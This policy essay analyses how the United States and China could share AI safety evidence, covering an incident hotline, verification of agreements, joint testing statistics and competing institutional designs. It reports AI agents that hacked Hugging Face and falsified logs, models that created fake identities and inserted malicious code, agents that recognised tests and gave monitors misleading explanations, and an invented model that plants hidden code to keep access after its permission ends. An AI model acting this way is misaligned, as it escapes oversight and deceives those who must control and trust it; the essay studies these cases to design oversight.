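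The agreement Bessent described covers much more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. The White House and a Chinese government summary both recorded the Lima agreement, while Bessent was describing a private conversation. Xi's quoted words are consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance.

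It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November or the leaders' conversation replaced it. No public information about the official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen, shows that either government shared test results or other technical data with the other.

### Who would answer the incident channel?

Neither government has named the agency that will run the incident channel, explained how the channel will work or said what counts as an incident, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much each government prioritised it.

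Finding the right staff will be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some relevant role, from the Treasury and State departments to the National Security Agency. None is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with a rival about risk. China has a similar problem, with several ministries, the internet regulator and the armed forces involved. Bessent and He, the most visible negotiators, mainly deal with economic policy, so while they can get a message to their leaders, they would need specialists to explain it.

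VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked several American experts what the channel might carry. Their suggestions included:

- an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission;
- an accidental cyberattack that causes serious physical or economic harm, for example by shutting down a hospital;
- unexpected behaviour during AI research;
- a deliberate attack that uses AI.

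Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes.

A recent incident shows why technical staff matter. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, US officials could telephone to say that nobody had ordered the attack. Before believing them, Chinese officials would probably want records of what the agents had done, and those records might be false. A channel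 that carried only assurances would still help prevent a hasty response, but it could do little to establish what had happened.

### Why each side holds back

American officials worry mainly that cooperation would help China catch up. Bucknall and colleagues describe this risk and others. Safety research can improve a model's performance as well as its behaviour, and the weaker partner may gain more from it. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, can reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. A partner could also hide a weakness in software that the two sides build together. These risks are much lower for some research topics than for others.

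According to VietNamNet, Trump said after the September summit that the United States was far ahead and that a country in the lead does not want to share. Former US official Chris McGuire thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

A related fear is that China could use talks to persuade American companies to slow down, so that Chinese ones could gain ground even if the talks produced nothing. Khrushchev had a similar suspicion about the technical talks of 1958. The argument is weak against the present dialogue, because Trump has ruled out negotiating limits on AI development and the incident channel does not require anyone to stop work. It would be stronger if the talks turned to a pause or a cap on new models.

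Chinese leaders' recorded complaints are mostly about restrictions on technology. In Lima, Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning tight controls on a limited set of technologies (KIOS, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). Li warned in 2025 that monopolies and controls could make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cairns, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*, 2025). On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

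This resentment could extend to safety rules. The IDAIS statement from Venice suggested that countries might make access to their markets conditional on meeting global safety standards, and mentioned devices on AI chips as a possible way to check compliance. To a Chinese official, both could look like disguised export controls. The London statement particularly emphasized delaying models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. Such a rule would heavily burden Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading models of this kind.

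There are also technical reasons for such proposals. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The suspicion is evidently not universal among Chinese experts, since Chinese scientists signed the Venice statement, though they did so as individuals.

Former American officials told Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese delegates a reason to reveal less, which can add to the distrust.

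## What evidence on AI safety can be shared between rivals

An evidence channel is a standing arrangement for passing technical findings between states so that each can check them. A government that joins one wants to learn about its rival's models without revealing much about its own. Whether it can do both depends on what it sends. A set of test questions reveals much less than the scores of an unreleased model and is much easier to check.

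### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it reveals about capability | Can the other side check it? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Little, apart from ways to get the best out of a model | Yes, by running the test | Institutes, universities and companies |
| Test results | How strong a particular model is, and where it is weak | Only with access to the same model | Mostly the developer |
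| Incident reports | What a model did against instructions, and which defences failed | Partly, if the harm reached its own systems | Developers, victims and some government testers |
| Safety techniques | How a developer trains and controls its models | Yes, by trying them on its own models | Developers and universities |
| Means of checking a claim | Little in principle, though inspectors may learn about chips and security | Only if it trusts the equipment | Largely unbuilt |

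Test methods are the easiest to exchange because many are already public. The British and Singaporean institutes publish their evaluation software, Inspect and Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in its first joint test, partly to see how well they worked together.

Some parts of a method are more sensitive. Evaluators use *elicitation* techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and these can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build this into their models' standing instructions. Test questions also lose their value if they leak, because a model that has trained on them will score too high. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same network under its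 new name, suggests keeping questions or answers private. This is awkward for rivals, since each would want to inspect the questions first.

Test results reveal more and are harder to check. An American institute can download many of the leading Chinese models and repeat a Chinese test on them, but a Chinese institute would have to take more on trust because it cannot download the best models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

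Incident reports can embarrass whoever sends them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute documented while testing the hacking skills of American models. Among other things, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. A rival can learn from such a report what a model can do and how it got around its restrictions. A government will probably be more willing to share one when the harm has already reached the rival's country, because the rival then knows some of what happened.

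Bucknall and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. A common definition of an incident would let countries collect comparable records at home, even if they exchanged only a few of them. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 still has no common definition.

Safety techniques are often *dual-use information*, knowledge that makes a technology safer but can also make it stronger or easier to misuse. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better behaved and more useful. A developer who shares an improved version of the technique may therefore help a competitor improve its product.

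### Which areas carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues tried to identify the technical safety work that rivals could do together at the lowest risk. They rated four areas on the dangers that make governments hold back: advancing the most capable AI generally, helping a rival more than oneself, exposing other secrets (such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure) and giving a partner an opportunity to do harm. The ratings, arranged here from lowest risk to highest, were:

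| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

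Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or for protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Bucknall and colleagues considered protocols and verification research the easier areas but did not advise against working on the other two.

Verification is well suited to sharing between rivals because it confirms a claim already made, whereas an evaluation may discover something new. A method for proving how much computing power went into training a model does not help anyone train a better one. The parties can also limit in advance what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew roughly what the others could see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing joint tools in public and paying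 people to find flaws, to guard against hidden back doors.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The researchers did not try to measure the benefits of working together, and they say their lists of risks and areas are incomplete. None of the 22 gave a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese official might well see more danger than they did in, say, a monitoring device built into an American-designed chip.

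A low rating can also mean that rivals share little of value. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain what everyone already knows, so they provide almost no new evidence about any model. The rating for verification mostly covers research into methods, which is a much smaller step than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues have the better argument on verification research, since neither government is likely to trust a verification tool that the other built alone. RAND's caution makes more sense for elicitation and for tests that involve weapons.

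### What happened with nuclear locks

In the best-known case of a country sharing a safety technique with its enemy, the United States explained the basic idea of the *permissive action link* to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed such controls in a public speech in Michigan.

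The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this history in a 2024 article, *Keep your enemies safer*. Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for the success. Both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Once Soviet engineers knew that a weapon could require a code from higher command, they could design a lock to fit their own weapons without an American blueprint.

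Later attempts went less well. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to civil nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material, but the United States did not share its weapon locks, and the programme ended amid accusations of Chinese espionage. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan training and security equipment but again held back the locks. Some Pakistanis feared that American devices would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

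The technology had changed in the meantime. Modern locks sit deep inside a weapon's electronics, so a useful explanation might reveal how the weapon works. Specialists would also need to trust each other before spending a long time together to pass on unwritten skills. RAND concludes from the case that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later.

Some AI safety ideas, like the early lock, can be shared without revealing any code. An engineer can explain in a sentence why an agent should need a person's approval before it changes its own permissions, and a rival can build the control from that explanation. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably is closer to the modern lock, because the details that make it work, including the training data and the reward system, are also part of what makes the model good.

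### Checking a claim about a model

Suppose a government says that a developer tested its new model before release and that the model stayed within an agreed limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task of checking such claims into four parts. The other side must confirm that:

1. the declared model really was trained, and produced its outputs, in the way the developer says;
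2. the test results are correct;
3. the developer has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres;
4. nobody is running a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

The last two matter because a developer could otherwise submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. A computer that both sides had inspected could analyse the hardware data while keeping the model confidential.

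Most of the hardware is not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chips and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that low-tech methods would be critical if governments needed verification soon. Verification research may be among the safest subjects for rivals to work on together, but they will not have much to exchange for some time.

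Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That covers the training of leading models but not small changes to a finished model, which might be enough to weaken its safeguards.

### Why seismology was easier

Seismologists in one country could study a nuclear explosion in another, but training an AI model sends no comparable signal across a border. Satellite photographs of a large data centre give some idea of its computing power, but they cannot show what a model can do or whether it follows instructions.

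Public research institutes ran many of the seismic stations, and their governments could agree to share the readings. But companies hold most of the evidence on AI safety, so a government that promised test results to a rival would first have to obtain them from a developer with commercial secrets to protect.

The most important results may concern models that outsiders have never used, and a joint test of public models would not cover them. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other internal work, and the company had no plans to release it. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety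 concerns over unreleased AI models* says the report drew on more than two dozen sources.

Seismic measurements also stay useful for longer than AI test results. Once scientists know how well the rock under a test site carries waves, they can apply that knowledge for decades. An AI result applies to one version of a model, used with particular tools and instructions. The tests themselves become less useful once several models get nearly everything right, because the scores no longer distinguish between them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a proposal to revise legal thresholds for the computing power used in training as often as every couple of months.

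Models can also recognise some tests, as both international reports on AI warned. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise of the institutes' network, in which agents occasionally identified their surroundings as simulated. One created a false identity as instructed but added a warning to use such "simulations" responsibly. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios's sources said that some internal models had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Seismologists had to allow for governments hiding explosions, but not for rock behaving differently when it was measured.

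### Five failures in 500 trials

Two honest institutes could still disagree. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute test whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. They agree that it should obey no more than 2% of the time. They run 500 trials, and the agent fails five.

The observed failure rate is 1%, but another 500 trials might give a different number. A standard method for small counts gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The upper end is the failure rate *p* at which an agent would have only a 2.5% chance of failing five times or fewer:

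Σ (k = 0 to 5) C(500, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(500 − k) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 2.3%

If the institutes have agreed that the whole interval must lie below 2%, the agent does not pass.

One institute then reads the transcripts and argues that three of the five failures were faulty trials, because a simulated tool had crashed. Without them, the agent has failed 2 times in 497, and the upper end of the interval drops to about 1.4%, which is low enough for the agent to pass. Like the American and Soviet seismologists in 1959, the institutes disagree about which data to count, though nobody has falsified any.

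Excluding just two of the failures would have been enough for the agent to pass. Excluding three successful trials would have changed almost nothing, since 5 failures in 497 trials still put the upper end of the range for the failure rate at about 2.3%. An institute that wants the agent to pass therefore has a strong reason to look for faults in the failed trials and very little reason to look for them in the successful ones.

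The institutes could prevent this by deciding beforehand what makes a trial faulty, and by having someone apply the rule to all 500 trials without seeing whether the agent passed. They would also have to decide whether to count the faulty trials. In their exercise, Seah and colleagues marked some trials "NA", for instance when a technical failure made it impossible to judge the agent's behaviour. Some graders used "NA" much more readily than others. Seah and colleagues included these trials in the total when calculating the pass rate, so an "NA" counted against the agent, but left them out when measuring how often human and AI graders disagreed. Either treatment is defensible, but in the invented test the choice would decide the result.

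The two institutes also need to agree on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers assume officials must show a model is dangerous, while others want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The interval from 0.3% to 2.3% includes the limit, so it doesn't establish whether the agent meets it. The agent therefore fails if its developer has to prove compliance, but passes if the other side has to prove a violation.

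A larger test would leave less to argue about. With 500 trials, the agent can pass only if it fails at most three times. An agent whose true failure rate was 1%, half the limit, would pass only about 26% of the time. With 1,000 trials, its chance of passing would rise to about 70%, and with 2,000, to about 95%.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, which they may not be. If the institutes used 50 tasks and ran each ten times, all five failures could come from a single task, and the verdict would depend on whether that task was fair. In the hacking part of the joint exercise, evaluators gave two models ten attempts at each task. On one set of 79 tasks, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the cases. Repeating a task therefore improves the estimate for that task, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would do on different ones.

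Grading could matter even more. A grader who wrongly failed 1% of 500 trials would report five failures by an agent that had made no mistakes. In the joint exercise, AI graders disagreed with human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Part of the disagreement was over agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which people counted as a failure and some AI graders did not. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. An American–Chinese test in two languages could therefore find a difference between the languages that came from the grader rather than the agent.

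Swapping one AI grader for another can also change the outcome. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges in war games, replacing one company's model with another's changed between 30 and 66 of 378 outcomes. War games leave more room for judgement than most safety tests, so the effect would probably be smaller here. But with a limit of 2%, even a much smaller effect could reverse the verdict.

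The institutes must also fix the version of the agent, its settings and its tools. In the hacking tests, British, European Union and Australian evaluators started from the same settings and changed them one at a time. Most changes made little difference, although one model did worse when its output was more random. The choice of tasks had by far the largest effect, so negotiators should probably spend most of their time on it. They would also need to decide whether to test the bare model or the finished product with its filters. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems but have not settled how.

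Existing guidance covers only some of this. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, score every model by the same rules, and check AI graders against human ones. But its guidance excludes most questions about agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, all of which the hypothetical test involves. NAAIMES's ten members do not include China, so a Chinese institute would have had no say in the guidance.

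Even the network's members have little practice at joint testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises, the last in July 2025 without the United States. In the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore's institute ran the agents and sent the results to the others for grading. Rivals probably could not work this way, because whoever runs the trials could discard an embarrassing one before anyone else saw it. The American and Chinese institutes would each want to watch the trials as they ran, or to number them in advance and receive a complete record of all 500.

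## Which design features would suit a channel for AI safety evidence

Before two institutes can test an AI agent together, someone has to settle the rules, decide who keeps the records and arrange for the results to reach officials who can act on them. Scientists in earlier disputes set up bodies to do similar jobs. Nine features of those bodies are worth comparing, and each helped in some cases and fell short in others.

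| Feature | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Personal capacity | Pugwash met three weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia | Members of the WHO's COVID-19 group could not get China's data |
| Private talks with a public summary | Pugwash participants spoke in private, and heads of government received the proceedings | A 1964 press release cost Pugwash support in Washington |
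| Technical mandate without policy advice | Seismologists designed a monitoring network before any treaty existed | The experts of 1958 in effect decided how much risk to accept |
| Neutral host and mixed funding | Sweden and Norway provided leaders for the seismologists' group | The IPCC relied heavily on American money, which stopped |
| Long fixed mandate | The seismologists had time for three worldwide tests | The Arctic Council was permanent, but seven members still paused their work |
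| Government approval of text | Governments found it hard to dispute IPCC findings they had approved | Delegates cut accurate emissions figures in 2014 |
| Measurement rules agreed early | Stations in 37 countries exchanged compatible readings in 1984 | Soviet scientists used the 1958 specification to reject new data |
| Access to decision-makers | Soviet scientists could take the case against missile defence to their leaders | Khrushchev apparently misread an informal hint about inspections |
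| Substitute when a state leaves | A second American academy took the vacant seat at IIASA | Nobody could replace the patient data that China withheld |

### How far AI resembles the earlier cases

Serving in a personal capacity still lets experts take part when their government objects. Two Americans sit on the UN panel even though the United States voted against its appointments. But many AI experts also have obligations to an employer. A researcher from Anthropic or Zhipu who attends as an individual still owes the company confidentiality, which probably covers what the other side most wants to know. Personal capacity therefore suits discussions of test methods, but does little to help experts share results for an unreleased model, which would need the company's agreement.

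AI incidents are best discussed in private, because a company will admit less about a failure if its customers and competitors are listening. A public summary could describe the test, the scoring rules and who ran it, so that outsiders could repeat the test on models they have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) instead publish joint appeals, in which scientists tell officials what they want but include little that a sceptical engineer could check.

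A purely technical mandate is harder to keep to in AI than in seismology. For example, a rule that an agent may fail at most 2% of the time is a decision about how much harm to tolerate, even though it sounds technical. Governments should make that decision before testing starts.

A narrow mandate can also keep out disputes that testers cannot settle. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American proposal left out export controls on chips. This separation held in an early test in November. The United States had just tightened the controls, yet neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. It may not hold through many more such tests, since analysts told CNA that China was prepared to answer further restrictions in kind. The United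 States and China are also competing over AI itself, whereas the war that the IPCC worked through was not about climate science.

Singapore is the obvious neutral host, since researchers from both countries already meet there. Funding is harder to arrange. AI companies could easily pay, but the testers would then depend on the firms whose models they test. Governments could instead pay fixed, capped shares, so that the budget would survive if one of them left.

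Long mandates would help AI testers for the same reason they helped seismologists, who needed years to learn one another's methods. The UN panel has no assured mandate beyond September 2027. A group of testers should have a long mandate but replace its tests often, because AI tests go out of date quickly.

Government approval is better suited to test procedures than to test results, because delegates cannot sensibly negotiate a failure rate. Governments could approve the procedure, preferably before anyone knows whose model will perform badly. A government that had done so would find it harder to reject the result.

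The case for agreeing measurement rules early is at least as strong as it was in 1958. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts in an evaluation can significantly alter a model's score. The rules also need to mean the same thing in both languages. When Washington and Beijing announced their own dialogue, their wording differed. In the texts quoted by ChinaTechNews, the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". To avoid the trouble of 1959, negotiators should also agree how new evidence can change the rules.

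The channel should reach company executives as well as ministers, because companies make many of the decisions about AI. Executives can stop using a model internally long before a government orders them to, so a channel that reached only ministers might warn people who could not act that day. The gravest warnings should go higher still. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

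Evidence from China would be easier to replace than evidence from the United States. If China's institutes withdrew, others could still download and test many of the leading Chinese models. If the American institute withdrew, Britain's could replace some of its evidence, since it already tests American models, but only while the companies allowed it. Nobody outside the company could replace evidence about a model that its developer does not share.

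### Five competing proposals

Researchers have proposed several kinds of body, and they disagree mostly about how much control to give governments.

One possible design is a broad panel like the IPCC. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) advised the UN to have governments and scientists write reports together over a cycle of several years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. They knew this would be slow, but officials who spend years on a text come to know the subject and one another, and their governments are more likely to accept the findings.

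Pouget and colleagues also considered two models with looser government control. In the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, governments approve the summaries in less detail, and authors can draw on local knowledge and reports that have not been peer-reviewed. The UN's committee on atomic radiation lets governments supply data and review drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the economic side of the technology. A year later, the UN created an AI panel that resembles the radiation committee more than the IPCC.

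Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report, and an elected council of 40 governments would approve it. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 voted. At the IPCC, by contrast, a single delegation can hold up a sentence. Fourteen governments could still block the whole report, so the rule would help against a lone objector but much less against a large bloc. It remains untried for AI because the UN gave the 40 seats to individuals, not governments.

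In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) doubted that a politically representative panel could reach a scientific consensus. The group included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. Climate scientists can resist political pressure partly because their field is mature; a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, so Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the governments. They thought less formal panels, with less political authority, might cope better with rapid change.

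Pouget and colleagues wanted a narrow expert report as well as the broad panel. Independent academics would write it at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. It would continue the British-led Safety Report, whose first mandate lasted only one year, but would have a permanent home and involve more countries. The Irish adviser to the interim edition had dissented from its "excessively negative" tone, which shows why many governments would not accept a report on risks as a full account of AI.

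They compared three possible hosts for the narrow report:

- The network of AI safety institutes had technical expertise but represented few countries.
- The OECD had long experience of yearly technical reports but was a club of mostly rich nations.
- The International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations, was independent and inclusive but had less reliable funding.

Pouget and colleagues rated the network as the least vulnerable to political disputes because its members were few and friendly with each other. That rating now looks too generous, since the United States took no part in the network's last published joint exercise. Pouget and colleagues also suggested obtaining company data through trusted intermediaries, who would remove sensitive details before passing findings to scientists.

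A dialogue between the United States and China needs the least agreement to start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further in remarks prepared for 10 November 2026, saying he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two delegations can do this without a secretariat or a treaty, but their dialogue would leave out every other country that an AI failure might harm, as well as Britain's experienced testers.

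The fourth proposal is a standing technical group that runs joint tests, much as the seismologists did. Scholefield and colleagues go furthest, proposing a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and could order a pause. Each institute would have to accept the others' results, because security rules may prevent it from closely examining models built in other countries. They also cite the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, which would make it hard to decide when to lift a pause.

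Ho and colleagues suggested a research project that would give leading scientists computing power and access to advanced models. They worried that companies would refuse access and that the project would draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they were most useful. A group that only ran tests and could not pause anything would be easier to create. It could begin with public models, as the seismologists began with simple readings before exchanging full recordings.

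Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants a research conference to take the lead. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has a scientific reputation that government summits lack. Bommasani proposes three trials that would need few resources: a working group that meets through the year, a special track for papers that reconcile conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. Suitable subjects would include which evaluations to trust and how to decide which models a law should cover.

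Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about the danger may still agree on how to measure it. Bommasani also acknowledges that experts seeking consensus may play down extreme possibilities, on which AI experts disagree most, because it is easier to agree on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. The quarrel over sanctions at NeurIPS is a more immediate problem for rivals, though, because a conference that has to exclude some of one side's scientists cannot credibly represent both.

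### An invented incident

Suppose a company in California uses an unreleased model to write its software. An engineer discovers that the model has been adding hidden code that lets it keep using a computer after its permission has run out. Some of this code is already in a free software library used by hospitals in several countries, including China. The company stops the model and traces the behaviour to a training method that Chinese developers probably use too.

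Chinese officials would want to know which library to repair and how to check their own models for the same behaviour. Four things have to happen first:

1. The company tells the US government.
2. American testers confirm what the model did.
3. US officials decide to warn China.
4. Chinese experts check the warning.

None of the five proposed bodies could force the company to report unless governments gave it that power by treaty. The company might prefer to wait until it has a fix ready and its lawyers have considered who could sue. Each country would therefore need the domestic reporting rules that the consultant Paul Triolo called for.

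An IPCC-like panel would probably delay the news for years. Even if the company published an account, the panel would have to fit it into a draft, and a delegate could object to the sentence identifying the country. The panel that Morse and colleagues propose would be faster, because one of its working groups could publish a special report as a preliminary draft without waiting for governments. It would still depend on what the company chose to tell it.

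The narrow expert report could be updated within weeks. If an intermediary had first removed the names of the company and the library to protect commercial secrets, Chinese developers would learn that the training method was risky, but the hospitals would not know what to repair.

A small unofficial dialogue could be faster still. Someone at the company might telephone a Tsinghua professor they knew from an earlier meeting. But the caller would probably be breaking an employment contract, and officials in Beijing could not tell whether the call expressed a private worry or carried a message from Washington. Similar confusion seems to have led Khrushchev into a serious mistake over inspections.

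The official incident channel would remove that doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that alerts could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and actions by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack. Hidden code in hospital software would fit both descriptions. But the channel still had no public threshold or staff on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

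Chinese experts who received only an alert could inspect the library, because it is public, and would find the hidden code. But they could not inspect the model, so some would suspect that an American spy agency had planted the code and was blaming an AI system.

A standing technical group would help most here, because its members would already have agreed which records a company should preserve and what an incident report should contain. The American institute could send its Chinese counterpart a test that brings out the behaviour, and the Chinese institute could run it on Chinese models. If several of those models also added hidden code, the American explanation would become much more believable, without anyone handing over a model. The group would stall if the company refused to let American testers reproduce the behaviour, or if Washington decided that the test revealed too much about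 the unreleased model's abilities.

A research conference would be too slow to help the hospitals, since a paper takes months to write and review. A conference held before the incident could help by getting researchers to agree on a good test for hidden code.

The best route therefore combines a reporting law in each country, an official channel for the alert and a technical group to check it. If the model were Chinese, the company might tell its government sooner, but the government might then be slower to tell anyone else, judging by its response to requests for COVID-19 data.

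### Objections to relying on these precedents

There are only about a dozen cases, and historians tend to study the famous ones. Including the failures since 2020 corrects this bias only a little. The design features also tended to occur together. The seismologists' group, for example, had a long mandate, neutral leadership and a narrow task, so nobody can say which mattered most.

The most useful comparison is between the Geneva talks of 1958–59 and the group that began work there in 1976, because the same superpowers worked on nearly the same problem with a different design. Even so, the later group had an easier time partly because no treaty depended on its findings. The cases are therefore a better guide to how a body can break down than to whether a new one will succeed.

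Another objection is that gathering evidence gives governments an excuse to delay, as some American officials may have hoped when they backed the IPCC. Governments can guard against this by not holding back their own safety rules until the channel produces evidence. They could also set a date for each joint test, after which either institute may report its own result.

China, by contrast, is concerned that coordinating the pace of AI development could be a way to hold back Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A channel limited to tests and incidents should worry Beijing less than talks about slowing AI development.

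Leaks are a more serious problem. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A leak could help criminals as well as a rival, since anyone who learned of the hidden code before the hospitals removed it could try to exploit it. Officials could send the alert and the repair immediately and hold back the technical details until most users were safe. They could also exchange tests instead of models. Even so, a warning about hidden code would unavoidably reveal that an American model can write it.

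Companies or states might also capture the body. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the panel for smoothing over its members' disagreements and relying heavily on developers' evidence. Araujo and colleagues recorded a related criticism of the first safety institutes, that their close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

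Morse and colleagues would bar people with current ties to companies or governments from the main expert committee. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies could comment through a separate council. This is a sensible balance, though it would keep most people with first-hand knowledge of unreleased models off the main committee. The rules offer less protection against governments than against companies, because a government can pressure university scientists it doesn't employ. Having institutes in both countries run every test would protect the results better than any membership rule.

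The two sides in the invented incident could have avoided much of the delay by settling questions beforehand, as the seismologists did. This partly answers the last objection, which is that these bodies are too slow for AI because the seismologists took 20 years and AI models change greatly in one. No scientific body would be fast enough while an AI agent was attacking a hospital, so officials would need the hotline.

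### Features that conflict and work that bodies could divide

No single body could have all nine features, because some of them conflict. Line-by-line approval commits governments to a text, but a report on AI can go out of date while they argue over it. Privacy encourages people to be candid but prevents outsiders from checking what they said. Participants close to their leaders can get a warning through to them, though foreign colleagues then have more reason to doubt their independence. Widening the membership makes a body fairer but usually slows it down.

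Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single institution can meet all these demands, and that several should divide the work. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. Having several institutions is useful for testing, because a result becomes more reliable when two institutes repeat the same test. Bommasani's warning holds for summaries, since a government can quote whichever it prefers if two panels publish conflicting ones.

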